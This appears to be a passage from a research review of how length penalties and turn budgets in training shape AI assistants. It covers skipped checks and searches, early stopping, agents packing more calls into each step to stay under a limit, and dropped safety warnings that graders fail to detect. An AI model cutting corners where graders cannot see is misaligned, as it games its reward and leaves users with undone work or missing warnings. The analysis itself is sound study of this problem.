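Developers who use a limit still have to choose a number. That number is an amount of effort rather than a penalty per unit of effort, which makes it easier to explain to a user but no easier to justify without evidence of what users will accept. Lamb and colleagues set their limits by measuring how much effort an agent used when trained only for success. In AppWorld they took six points in that distribution, from the 1st percentile to the 90th, which gave the larger model limits of 10 to 29 steps. A developer could set a limit on user effort the same way, by measuring the minutes of effort in simulated conversations, although that would show what the assistant currently requires of people, not what they want.

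Training on several budgets also lets users choose one. Someone in a hurry could allow one question, and someone with a complicated project could allow ten. In AppWorld, the agents followed even budgets they hadn't seen in training. Stating the budget wasn't enough to achieve this, because the agent trained only for success saw the same information but used about the same amount whatever its budget was. Even the best agents sometimes exceeded their limits, so a strict limit still needs software that stops the agent.

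An agent can get around a limit on the wrong quantity, just as it can with a weighted penalty. With a budget of 10 steps, the agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls to the apps per step. With a budget of 32 steps, they made 1.5 to 1.6, while the agent trained only for success made about one at any budget. Making more calls per step is efficient for software, but a limit on turns would also encourage an assistant to bundle its questions to the user.

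## When does pressure to be brief make an assistant cut corners?

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant to fix a program that adds the wrong tax to invoices. One assistant reads the tax rules, changes the code, runs the tests and reports the fix in two sentences. Another changes the first line that looks wrong and reports it in two sentences as well. Both replies are brief, but only the second assistant cut corners. Cutting corners means doing less of the work, by answering before the facts are in, skipping checks, leaving part of the task undone or stopping early. Being concise means saying the same thing in fewer words. (An assistant can also do all the work and leave out a warning, which the next section covers.)

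Counting visible tokens can't distinguish the two assistants, and neither can the task reward if the second assistant's guess happens to pass the tests.

### When skipping a check pays

Let $e$ be the chance that a check catches an error the assistant can then fix, $g$ the chance that the grader would have noticed that error, and $n$ the number of tokens the check takes. If success is worth 1 and each token costs $\lambda$, the check raises the average reward only if

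$$e\,g > \lambda n$$

CollabLLM's penalty for documents is 0.0001 per token, so a 500-token check lowers the reward by 0.05. If the check catches an error in one task out of ten and the grader detects every error, checking raises the expected reward by 0.10, so training favours it. If the grader detects only 40% of errors, the gain falls to 0.04 and training favours skipping the check, even though the user still gets the error. When the grader checks only part of the task, $g$ is zero for the rest, and any token penalty favours skipping checks there.

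Whether an assistant cuts corners also depends on how the developer applies the penalty. If failed attempts are penalized for length as well as successful ones, the assistant can learn to stop early on tasks it can't yet solve, as the previous section showed. If hard and easy tasks share one budget, a limit that trims padding from the easy ones can cut off necessary work on the hard ones. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a paper on agents that overuse tools, describes this problem with small fixed caps on tool calls, which can end a valid attempt at a complex problem before it finishes.

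### How far tokens fall before accuracy does

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, under increasing pressure to be brief. A wrong answer earned 0 and a correct answer of $L$ tokens earned $1 + \alpha/\sqrt{L}$, so a larger $\alpha$ rewarded brevity more. They trained the models on 3,200 grade-school problems from GSM8K and tested them on GSM8K, the harder MATH500, and AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The table shows the percentage correct for a 7-billion-parameter model, with tokens per answer in brackets.

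| α | GSM8K (easy) | MATH500 (medium) | AIME 2024 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6 (1,629) | 92.4 (4,141) | 54.7 (12,816) |
| 1 | 91.6 (429) | 91.2 (2,015) | 55.0 (9,301) |
| 4 | 90.1 (218) | 91.3 (1,906) | 55.7 (9,058) |
| 8 | 91.9 (139) | 88.5 (1,362) | 50.7 (9,618) |
| 10 | 87.6 (133) | 78.9 (816) | 42.3 (7,242) |

At $\alpha = 4$, answers to the medium problems were less than half as long and accuracy was about one point lower. At $\alpha = 10$, accuracy fell by 5 points on the easy problems, 13.5 on the medium ones and 12.4 on the hard ones, even though the hard answers were shortened the least. A difference of a few points on 30 AIME problems could be chance, but accuracy also fell sharply on MATH500.

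The formula was meant to put little pressure on the long answers that hard problems need. At $\alpha = 10$, cutting a correct answer from 10,000 tokens to 7,000 raises its reward only from 1.10 to 1.12. But training included no hard problems and capped every answer at 2,000 tokens, so the model was never trained on answers long enough for the pressure to be that weak. I suspect it learned to be brief on problems where that was safe and kept doing so on problems that needed longer answers.

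A developer who tested only on the kind of problem used in training could easily miss the loss of accuracy elsewhere. At the highest pressure Ling and colleagues tried on a smaller model, answers to GSM8K, the kind of problem used in training, became shorter and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.8%. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 74.6% on MATH500 and from 27.7% to 21.7% on AIME.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives a general reason to expect some loss. If $\text{Acc}(L)$ is the accuracy at length $L$, maximizing $\text{Acc}(L) - \lambda L$ leads to the length where

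$$\frac{d}{dL}\text{Acc}(L) = \lambda$$

Accuracy is still rising at that point, so the model stops before the peak. The proposed solution is to reward length early in training and penalize it only once accuracy has levelled off. That may help the model learn, but the same equation holds once the penalty applies, so delaying the penalty doesn't by itself remove the loss in accuracy.

### Shorter answers that stayed accurate

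The derivation takes the accuracy curve as given, but training can also teach a model to use its tokens more efficiently. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used one of the simplest length penalties, a score of zero for any answer over 4,000 tokens. They trained a model on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems and compared it with three models that other researchers had trained to be brief from the same starting model.

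| 7-billion-parameter model | MATH (% correct) | Tokens | AIME 2024 (% correct) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 93.6 | 3,999 | 55.4 | 13,241 |
| LC-R1 | 90.7 | 1,534 | 50.2 | 7,305 |
| AdaptThink | 91.4 | 2,005 | 53.1 | 10,250 |
| Laser | 93.5 | 1,759 | 55.2 | 5,691 |
| DLER | 94.2 | 1,634 | 55.6 | 3,230 |

Across five tests, DLER's answers were 69% shorter on average, and accuracy didn't fall on any of them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers were 77% shorter and accuracy rose on all five.

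Liu and colleagues blame earlier accuracy losses on the training algorithm more than on the penalty. When they normalized over the whole batch instead of dividing by each group's standard deviation, accuracy on AIME was about 3 points higher than with GRPO at a similar length. Ling and colleagues also had trouble with GRPO, and dropped it because lengths fell very fast and training concentrated on length at the expense of accuracy.

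DLER also lets a single update raise the probability of rare words by more than usual, including many, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", that often begin a second look at the problem. It discards problems on which all 16 attempts score the same. At the start of training, nearly half the problems scored zero on all 16 attempts, mostly because the answers ran over the length limit.

Much of the saving came from failed attempts. On AIME, the average number of reasoning steps fell from 736 to 131 in wrong answers and from 245 to 108 in correct ones. Stopping early on a problem the model can't solve doesn't lower its score on a mathematics test, but a user might still have wanted the partial work.

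The results don't show how accurate the model would have become with the same training but no length limit. DLER more than halved the length of a stronger 8-billion-parameter model's answers, but its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the public training problems were too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by scaling down the largest weight changes from training and adding only those to the original model. The answers were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

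### Agents that search and check less

Unlike a model solving a mathematics problem, an agent has to go and find things out, so there is more for it to skip.

In *Doing More with Less Tokens*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on 640 tasks with HERO, a method that rewards efficiency but puts success first. They tested the agents on 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent succeeds if its code passes all the task's tests. Their token counts include everything the agent read and wrote.

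| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Issues solved (%) | Tokens per issue (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 4.5 |
| GRPO, success only | 37.4 | 6.8 |
| Laser, length reward | 33.2 | 3.4 |
| OTC-GRPO, charge for tool calls | 32.4 | 4.0 |
| HERO without its success-first rules | 29.2 | 2.1 |
| HERO | 40.0 | 4.5 |

Without the success-first rules, the agent used less than half as many tokens as before training and solved fewer issues. Laser had cost almost no accuracy in mathematics, but here it solved four points fewer than GRPO without a length term. (The coding version used a different length setting.)

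Li and colleagues also rate agents with a combined score, the percentage of issues solved divided by $\sqrt{1+C}$, where $C$ is the number of tokens in millions. The agent without the success-first rules scores 16.6, the untrained agent 14.0 and the GRPO agent 13.4. So a combined score can rank an agent that has stopped doing needed work above one that solves eight more issues per hundred.

A small penalty can be enough to discourage necessary searches. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trains an agent that answers questions about images and can search for information. Two training runs differed only in whether the reward for a correct answer was reduced by 10% if the agent had searched at all. With the penalty, the agent searched on 82% of questions instead of nearly all of them, and its accuracy was lower on all five tests, averaging 47.7% compared with 52.6%.

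The agent trained with the 10% deduction for searching scored lower even when the deduction was counted. The agent that almost always searched would have earned about 47 points per 100 test questions after the deduction. The first agent could have earned at most 45, even if every answer it gave without searching was right. About a third of the training questions needed no search, which may have made skipping searches look better in training than it was on the tests.

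Checks are especially easy to mistake for waste because most of them find nothing. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) studied a group of models that solve short Python problems, one of which verifies the others' code. On one set of 100 problems, skipping the verifier saved about 16% of the tokens, and the pass rate rose from 69% to 70%. On another set, the pass rate fell from 63% to 61%. In two problems, both solvers had written the same wrong code, which the verifier would have repaired.

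### When the budget shrinks after training

An agent can also lose quality because someone tightens its limits after training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured this with a quantity called Pass@(K,T). It is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may take at most $T$ turns, a turn here being one action by the agent and the environment's response. If a single attempt within $T$ turns succeeds with probability $p$, then

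$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

for that task. With $p = 0.1$ and $K = 8$, this is 57%. Raising $K$ gives the agent more fresh starts, while raising $T$ gives it more time to recover within an attempt.

The table shows Pass@(K,T) with $K = 8$ for an 8-billion-parameter model before training, after GRPO with the full turn budget, and after BudgetMix, a variant described below. Each cell gives the result with a quarter of the maximum turns, then with all of them.

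| Task | Before training | GRPO, full budget | GRPO, BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a grid game | 34.0 / 58.5 | 31.9 / 78.0 | 40.8 / 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT, programming | 42.8 / 56.8 | 31.5 / 66.5 | 45.5 / 66.8 |
| BFCL, calling software functions | 4.8 / 37.8 | 3.8 / 45.0 | 10.5 / 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries | 29.8 / 40.8 | 27.0 / 49.4 | 33.1 / 50.4 |

The GRPO agent beat the untrained model on every task when it had all its turns, but did worse on every task when it had only a quarter of them, trailing by more than 11 points in programming. An agent trained with PPO, however, kept its lead in FrozenLake.

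Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing a smaller model's actions in the same situations before and after training. The trained version chose a better next action than the untrained one in only 47% of programming situations and 43% of FrozenLake situations. When the researchers planted an error in the preceding step, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. Training had mostly improved the model's ability to recover from mistakes, which requires extra turns.

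These agents were trained without a length penalty, so the reversal points to a risk of adding a turn limit to a finished agent but doesn't show what a penalty does in training. The measure also counts the best of eight attempts, whereas a person usually gets one attempt from an assistant.

During training, BudgetMix draws a different turn limit for each task, from 10% to 100% of the maximum. The agent is given this limit, and attempts that run out of turns before finishing get no reward. Averaged across both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix scored 7.5 points higher than full-budget training when agents had a quarter of the maximum turns, and no lower when they had all of them.

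In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a small mathematics model with up to five attempts per problem and no penalty for using them. A second attempt raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%. When the same model was trained with single attempts, a second attempt raised accuracy only from 42.3% to 43.2%. A heavy penalty per turn could discourage the retries from which the first model learned to use feedback.

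### Brevity instructions at use time

Developers can also make a finished model briefer without retraining it, by changing an instruction or a setting. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes two such changes that Anthropic made to its coding agent and later reversed.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. It had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

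The other change was to the default reasoning effort. Anthropic had lowered it from high to medium on March 4 because some users were waiting so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much less delay for most tasks. Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

The account doesn't establish that the word limits made the agent skip steps. They may have, if the model partly uses the text between tool calls to work out what to do next. Anthropic also says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and a separate bug that discarded earlier reasoning caused some of the complaints.

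Turn limits at use time more clearly hurt performance. When Li and colleagues applied one to their untrained coding model, tokens fell by a third and the share of issues solved fell from 32.8% to 29.0%. For the HERO agent, the share solved fell from 40.0% to 36.0%. A developer can remove a limit in a day, but undoing a trained habit takes more training.

### Which remedies hold up?

A stricter grader raises $g$, so fewer skipped checks go unnoticed. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. The model had up to four attempts, and the reward shrank with each one. During training, the average number of attempts fell from 3.86 to 3.14 and the length of each from about 220 tokens to under 130, while the share of programs that passed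 verification rose modestly. But strict grading isn't enough by itself. The HERO agent without success-first rules also had to pass every test, and it still got worse.

*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods some developers use to avoid penalizing length where this might harm accuracy. The simplest gives wrong answers no reward, but Ling and colleagues already used this rule when their accuracy collapsed. Even under this rule, the model can gain by risking a short answer. At $\alpha = 10$, a correct answer earns 2.0 at 100 tokens and 1.5 at 400, so a 100-token answer that is right 80% of the time earns 1.6 on average, more than a 400-token answer that is always right.

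HERO has a stronger gate, which gives efficiency no weight until more than 60% of the 16 attempts at a task succeed, and then increases the weight gradually. HERO also never discourages a successful attempt or reinforces a failed one. Removing these rules together lowered the share of issues solved from 40.0% to 29.2%, averaged over three runs. This is the best evidence here that putting success first prevents corner-cutting. On two larger models, HERO solved about two percentage points more issues than GRPO with roughly 50–60% of the tokens.

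Budgets can also scale with difficulty. Liu and colleagues halved the limit to 2,000 tokens on problems each model usually solved. The smaller model's answers became 15% shorter with no clear loss in accuracy. The larger model's became 10% shorter, and its AIME score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%, which may be noise. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the length penalty on correct answers when few attempts at a problem succeed. *SAAS* (2026) applies the idea to search. It penalizes every search on questions the model can answer from memory, but on other questions it penalizes only searches beyond the number used in the shortest successful attempt.

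These methods measure difficulty by how often the model succeeds, which can understate the need for checks. A task the model completes 95% of the time without a check counts as easy and gets the full penalty, so training may remove the check that would have prevented the other 5% from failing.

A developer can instead reward the check directly. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, trained an agent to search once and then answer. With a reward for the final output alone, the agent ended up with no successful searches and no correct answers, even without a length penalty. Adding credit for useful searches to the total reward raised accuracy to 33%, and giving that credit at the search step raised it to 50%. Their GRPO method needs much more compute in long conversations because the number of sampled paths multiplies with every turn, reaching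 1,024 for four samples per turn over six turns.

The credit has to depend on whether the step was needed. When ProMMSearchAgent earned credit for any search, it searched on practically every question and averaged 48.8% accuracy. When it earned credit only for searching where its own knowledge fell short, it searched on 89% of questions and averaged 52.8%. It was no more accurate than the version with neither credit nor penalty, so the credit mainly reduced the number of searches. Giving this credit more weight lowered accuracy to 49.5%.

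In most conversations, nobody knows in advance which checks will matter. Zhu and colleagues could compute the exact value of each move in FrozenLake, and rewarding those values helped under tight budgets. For function calls they had no such values, and methods that assign finer credit did about as well as plain GRPO. Developers could get around this by planting known errors in some training tasks, though none of these papers tries it. If a fifth of the tasks contained a mistake that only a check would reveal, $e$ would be about 0.2 instead of the 0.02 in the second set of Python problems, and the benefit of a check could outweigh even a fairly heavy penalty.

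## When does brevity remove warnings that the user needs?

An assistant can do all the work and still shorten its reply by leaving out a warning. Warnings are especially at risk under a length penalty because every warning adds to the penalty, but warnings rarely benefit the user, and usually only after the conversation has ended.

### A warning worth 36 seconds

Suppose a user asks how to reset a home router. The assistant explains which button to hold down and adds 30 words:

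*Before you press the button, check that you have your broadband username and password. The reset erases them, and without them you may have to phone your provider to reconnect.*

At average reading speed, the warning takes about 8 seconds. Suppose one user in 200 has no record of the password and would lose two hours without the warning. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so the warning saves an average of 36 seconds per user. It would be worth reading even if only one user in 900 needed it.

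A typical training reward counts the 8 seconds it takes to read the warning but not the harm the warning prevents. The task reward checks whether the instructions reset the router, and the simulated user thanks the assistant and leaves before anyone finds out that the internet is down. The warning's thirty words are about 40 tokens, so CollabLLM's penalty for documents would reduce the reward by 0.004. Nothing in the reward offsets that penalty, so the assistant gets the highest reward by leaving the warning out.

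Adding the two hours to the reward might not preserve the warning either. Suppose GRPO compares four replies that are identical except that two include the warning. In 99% of such groups, neither of the unwarned users needed it, so the rewards differ only by the 8 seconds of reading. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the replies without the warning get an advantage of +0.87 and those with it get −0.87. In the other 1%, an unwarned user loses two hours. The reply to that user gets −1.5, and the other three get about +0.5.

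The loss is some 950 times as large as the reading cost, but the rescaling makes it count for less than twice as much. Training would therefore still remove the warning. A bigger loss wouldn't change this, because −1.5 is the lowest advantage possible in a group of four. Leaving out the division, as Lamb and colleagues do, would keep the loss and the reading cost in proportion. (This is a derivation from the formula, and in practice replies also differ in other ways that would blur the effect.)

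### What assistants drop when users prefer short answers

Some of the experiments below shorten answers with an instruction or a stored preference, which shows what a trained model leaves out when it has to be brief. None of them train models with a length penalty.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about topics such as health, money, law and safety. In one, a storm has cut the power, and a user with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator out of the rain. The answer should warn against running it in the garage or near doors and windows, because of carbon monoxide. Each scenario has two or three such critical items, which protect the user or could change the decision.

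The question and the facts about the user stayed the same, but in one condition the assistant's memory also included the line "Prefers short, simple answers". Two language models graded each answer, and an item counted as missing only if both marked it absent. The table shows the percentage of answers that missed at least one critical item. The last column includes only answers that also gave no sign of leaving anything out.

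| Model | No stored preference | Prefers short answers | Prefers short answers, no sign of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 64 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 23 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 27 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Brevity may not explain all of its 48-point rise, since three irrelevant lines in memory alone raised its rate from 16% to 28%. The models also differ in how much they shorten their answers. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that the same instruction to be brief cut large models' responses by 60% and small models' by 15%.

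Cahyono's other analyses pool notes that the user prefers short answers with notes that the user is anxious. Answers written with these notes in memory missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers written without them, but only 3 points more often when the answers compared were the same length. Most of the increase is therefore associated with shorter answers, which is a concern for length penalties because they also shorten answers.

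The models still protected critical items better than optional ones, which the user could do without. Gemini's inclusion rate fell from 88% to 70% for critical items and from 45% to 23% for optional ones. A token penalty applies equally to both, so an assistant trained with one would depend on its existing habits to protect critical items, and further training could weaken those habits.

A short answer can keep part of a warning and still be poor advice. With the short-answer preference, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words. It told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors, but it didn't mention carbon monoxide. It also suggested a covered porch, which is usually attached to the house. A user who doesn't know the reason for the distance may well choose the porch instead.

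Brevity can also remove trade-offs. Twenty of the scenarios were choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly with two young children. Without the preference for brevity, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With it, Gemini picked one without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%, while GPT-6 Luna stayed at 3%.

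Cahyono did not find that these omissions clearly worsened decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% of its plans were harmful or uninformed without the preference and 22% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A capable model can fill the gaps from its own knowledge, but a worried person in a power cut may not be able to. User simulators in training are often capable models too, so they may do just as well without the warning, in which case the reward would not favor keeping it.

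The scenarios are a weakness of the test. One language model wrote them, another checked them, and the only person to review them was Cahyono, who is not an expert in these fields. Some of the items labeled "critical" may therefore not be critical.

### Short answers to false questions

Sometimes the missing caveat is that the question has a false premise. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions based on satirical stories in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model could pass by rejecting the premise or saying it knew of no such plan, and it failed if it presented the invented story as fact. Three of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, also judged all the answers by majority vote.

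About half the questions came with neutral instructions or none, and the rest came with an instruction to be concise. The instruction to be concise made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. GPT-4o and three Claude models were among the 11, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were not. Each question seems to have appeared in only one of the two styles, so the comparison is between different sets of questions, though this probably matters little because each set has over 400.

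Dora's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (2025), an article from Giskard, the benchmark's developer, suggests that the models failed because a good rebuttal needs more words. That can't be the whole reason, since "I know of no such plan" is only six words. Perhaps asking for a few words also makes a name look like the expected kind of answer. Either way, the experiment changes only the instructions, so it is good evidence that asking for brevity can make answers less reliable.

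The study left out reasoning models, and newer models may behave differently. Giskard (2025) later found that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier, but overall factuality doesn't show how a model responds when asked to be brief.

### Summaries that lose the limits of a study

Summaries of medical research may leave out caveats such as who took part in a study, what dose they took, or for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned statements about the people studied into statements about a whole category, past tense into present, or descriptions into recommendations.

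According to one original conclusion, weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. Llama 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

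Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so a summary can be shorter without claiming more. Claude models' summaries of abstracts didn't differ significantly from the originals either.

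This study observed omissions but didn't test the effect of length, since its three prompts differed in wording but not in the length of summary they requested. Some of the changes, such as replacing "was" with "is", save no tokens, so pressure to be brief can't fully explain the changes. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, which is a reason to test such instructions before relying on them.

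It's also less clear how much each change misleads readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that statements about whole categories can lead readers to overgeneralize, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. For example, a doctor may fill in limits that the statement omits and that a patient would miss.

### The case for fewer warnings

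Warnings take time to read, and most users don't need most of them. Let $p$ be the chance that the danger applies to a user, $r$ the chance that the warning then prevents the loss, $L$ the loss, and $t$ the reading time. The warning saves time on average if

$$p\,r\,L > t$$

The router example assumed that $r = 1$. If some users already know about the password and others ignore the advice, $r$ is lower. With $p$ at one in 200 and $L$ at two hours, the warning takes more time to read than it saves on average when $r$ falls below about 21%.

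Many routine disclaimers would fail this test. Users rarely learn anything new from "I'm not a doctor", and "consult a professional" gives them no reason to go today rather than next month. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers, includes a rule that an assistant recommending medical care should explain why and help the user prepare for the visit. This explanation and help make the warning longer but more likely to change what the user does.

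Too many warnings can also make users miss the one that matters. Suppose 90% of users notice the router warning when it appears alone, but only 30% notice it among nine routine warnings of the same length. The average time it saves then falls from 32 seconds to 11, and anyone who reads the other nine spends another 68 seconds. With these invented figures, a length penalty that removed only the nine routine warnings would leave users better off.

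How quickly attention falls in practice is an open question. Readers in the eye-tracking study described earlier paid more attention to the beginning of a reply than to the rest, so a disclaimer at the end is easier to miss. But that study didn't test warnings, and none of the experiments in this section measured whether people overlook an important warning when there are several. Researchers could test this by giving people the same answer with one, three or ten warnings and recording who acts on the important one.

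The same gap may make long answers look safer than they are in Cahyono's results. An item counts as present if it appears anywhere in the text, even if someone in a hurry would stop before reaching it. Gemini's 482-word median answer takes about two minutes to read, while the 38-word one takes ten seconds. I expect a 60-word answer that opens with the carbon monoxide warning would protect more people than either.

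### Why graders miss what isn't there

Having the grader penalize missing warnings may not work well, because language models are poor at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably language-model judges scored a flawed clinical note lower than a complete one. They made the pairs of notes from records of medical consultations, with a single error in each flawed note. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

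Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones (0.5 is chance). Rewording the instructions and combining several votes didn't make the judges usable on single notes. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. With both steps in a single prompt, the judge flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Checking each fact separately lowered these rates to 24.6% and 2.7%. Both methods missed most of the omissions, though physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

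Warnings are also harder for the judge to list. It can build its list for a clinical note from the transcript, because the note should contain what the doctor and patient said. The router warning isn't in the user's question, so the judge needs another source for that list.

### Rewards that protect the needed warning

Suppose a router reply without warnings is 200 tokens long, each warning adds 40, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. If success is worth 1, several possible rewards give these average scores:

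| Reward | No warning | Needed warning only | Needed warning plus nine routine ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize every token | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.940 |
| Exempt all warnings | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Exempt only the needed warning | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.944 |
| Count its omission as failure, always detected | −0.020 | 0.976 | 0.940 |
| Count its omission as failure, detected 36.9% of the time with 6.2% false alarms | 0.611 | 0.914 | 0.878 |

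Exempting warnings from the penalty keeps it from discouraging them but doesn't reward the assistant for including them. A broad exemption also encourages the assistant to add padding that looks like a warning. A developer could limit this by exempting only a fixed number of tokens for each required point.

Counting the omission as a failure gives the assistant a reason to include the needed warning and still discourages routine ones. Even the unreliable detector in the last row is more than good enough for this, because leaving out a warning saves so little. But a detector's misses aren't random. If it always overlooks a certain kind of omission, the assistant can leave out those warnings without being penalized.

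The developer also has to decide which warnings are needed. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) uses a strict standard for medical advice, classing a recommendation as safety-critical if omitting, delaying or mishandling it could cause severe harm within hours to days. That standard would cover the generator but not the router. At the other extreme, the grader in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) must look for the smallest omission that could cause even a very low level of harm. This approach may be useful for an audit, but in a reward it would push the assistant towards the last column of the table.

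A short checklist for each task is a reasonable compromise. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) recommends clinically guided checklists for mental-health answers that focus on safety rather than general usefulness. In training, an expert or a separate model could write two or three required points for each task before the assistant sees it. The grader would then check for each point instead of judging whether anything was missing.

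Cahyono tested a similar method at inference time. The assistant's memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user asked for things to be kept simple. One remedy was an instruction never to leave out important information and to say in one line if details were missing. The other had the model list one to three essential points before it saw the user's preferences, then include them in a short answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that missed a critical item.

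| Model | No preference or request | No remedy | Instruction | List first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 68 | 58 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 47 | 31 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 37 | 26 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 26 | 26 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 23 | 13 | 10 |

Listing the points first worked better than the instruction for every model except Claude Haiku 5.5, where the difference could be due to chance. It requires one extra call to the model and did not return any model to its original rate. Since the same model writes the list and the answer, a danger it fails to identify will be missing from both. An expert-written list would avoid this problem in training, but nobody can write one in advance for every question a real user might ask.

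With the instruction, most of the missing content stayed missing, but the gaps were much more visible. The share of answers that left something out without saying so fell to between 2% and 8%. Anthropic's withdrawn word limits for Claude Code made a similar exception for tasks that required more text, and that exception also relied on the model to recognize when it applied.

Offering details on request helps only if the user knows what to ask about, and "ask me for more details" doesn't mention any danger. A more specific offer, such as "ask me why the generator must stay away from the windows", is about as long as a warning that the exhaust contains carbon monoxide.

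## Do savings measured with simulated users hold for real people?

Most of the savings in turns and tokens reported so far come from conversations in which a language model played the user. Unlike a person, a simulated user doesn't tire as the conversation goes on, spend time typing, or lose patience with a long reply. Its instructions often include the right answer, and in those cases it doesn't have to judge whether to trust the assistant.

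The length of a simulated user's messages also depends on its instructions. Wu and colleagues' prompt for CollabLLM's simulated writer includes a rule headed "Minimize Effort", which calls for vague or incomplete requests early in the conversation. This rule keeps the user's messages short and creates the ambiguity that a clarifying question then resolves. A different prompt would change the number of user tokens and how much a clarifying question helps, so a measured saving depends partly on how the simulator is prompted.

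Real people can also give up, which can make a bad assistant look efficient. Suppose everyone finishes in 6 minutes with one assistant. A second assistant irritates a fifth of its users, who give up after 1 minute, while the rest take 6.5 minutes to finish. The second assistant averages 5.4 minutes, so it seems faster. Testing with simulated users that never give up in irritation wouldn't reveal this problem.

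### CollabLLM's study with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues had 201 crowd workers write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with the untrained model, the same model with the "proactive" prompt, or CollabLLM, without knowing which. They rated the conversation every three turns, and the document and the whole interaction at the end.

Writers using CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model and 15.6% less than those using the proactive prompt. In a summary published by Microsoft, Wu and colleagues report a saving of 129 seconds over the best baseline. Together, these figures imply that writers took about 21 minutes with the untrained model and 18.5 with CollabLLM.

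The CollabLLM paper also reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. This figure may refer to the share of people who rated their document 9 or 10, which was 17.6 percentage points higher with CollabLLM (56.9%) than with the untrained model (39.3%). Average ratings rose by much less. On a ten-point scale, CollabLLM scored 0.12 points higher than the best baseline for the document and 0.14 higher for the interaction.

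The results can be compared with the simulated document task, setting the untrained model to 100:

| | Assistant's tokens, simulated users | Time taken, real people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100 | 100 |
| Proactive prompt | 88 | 106 |
| CollabLLM | 80 | 90 |

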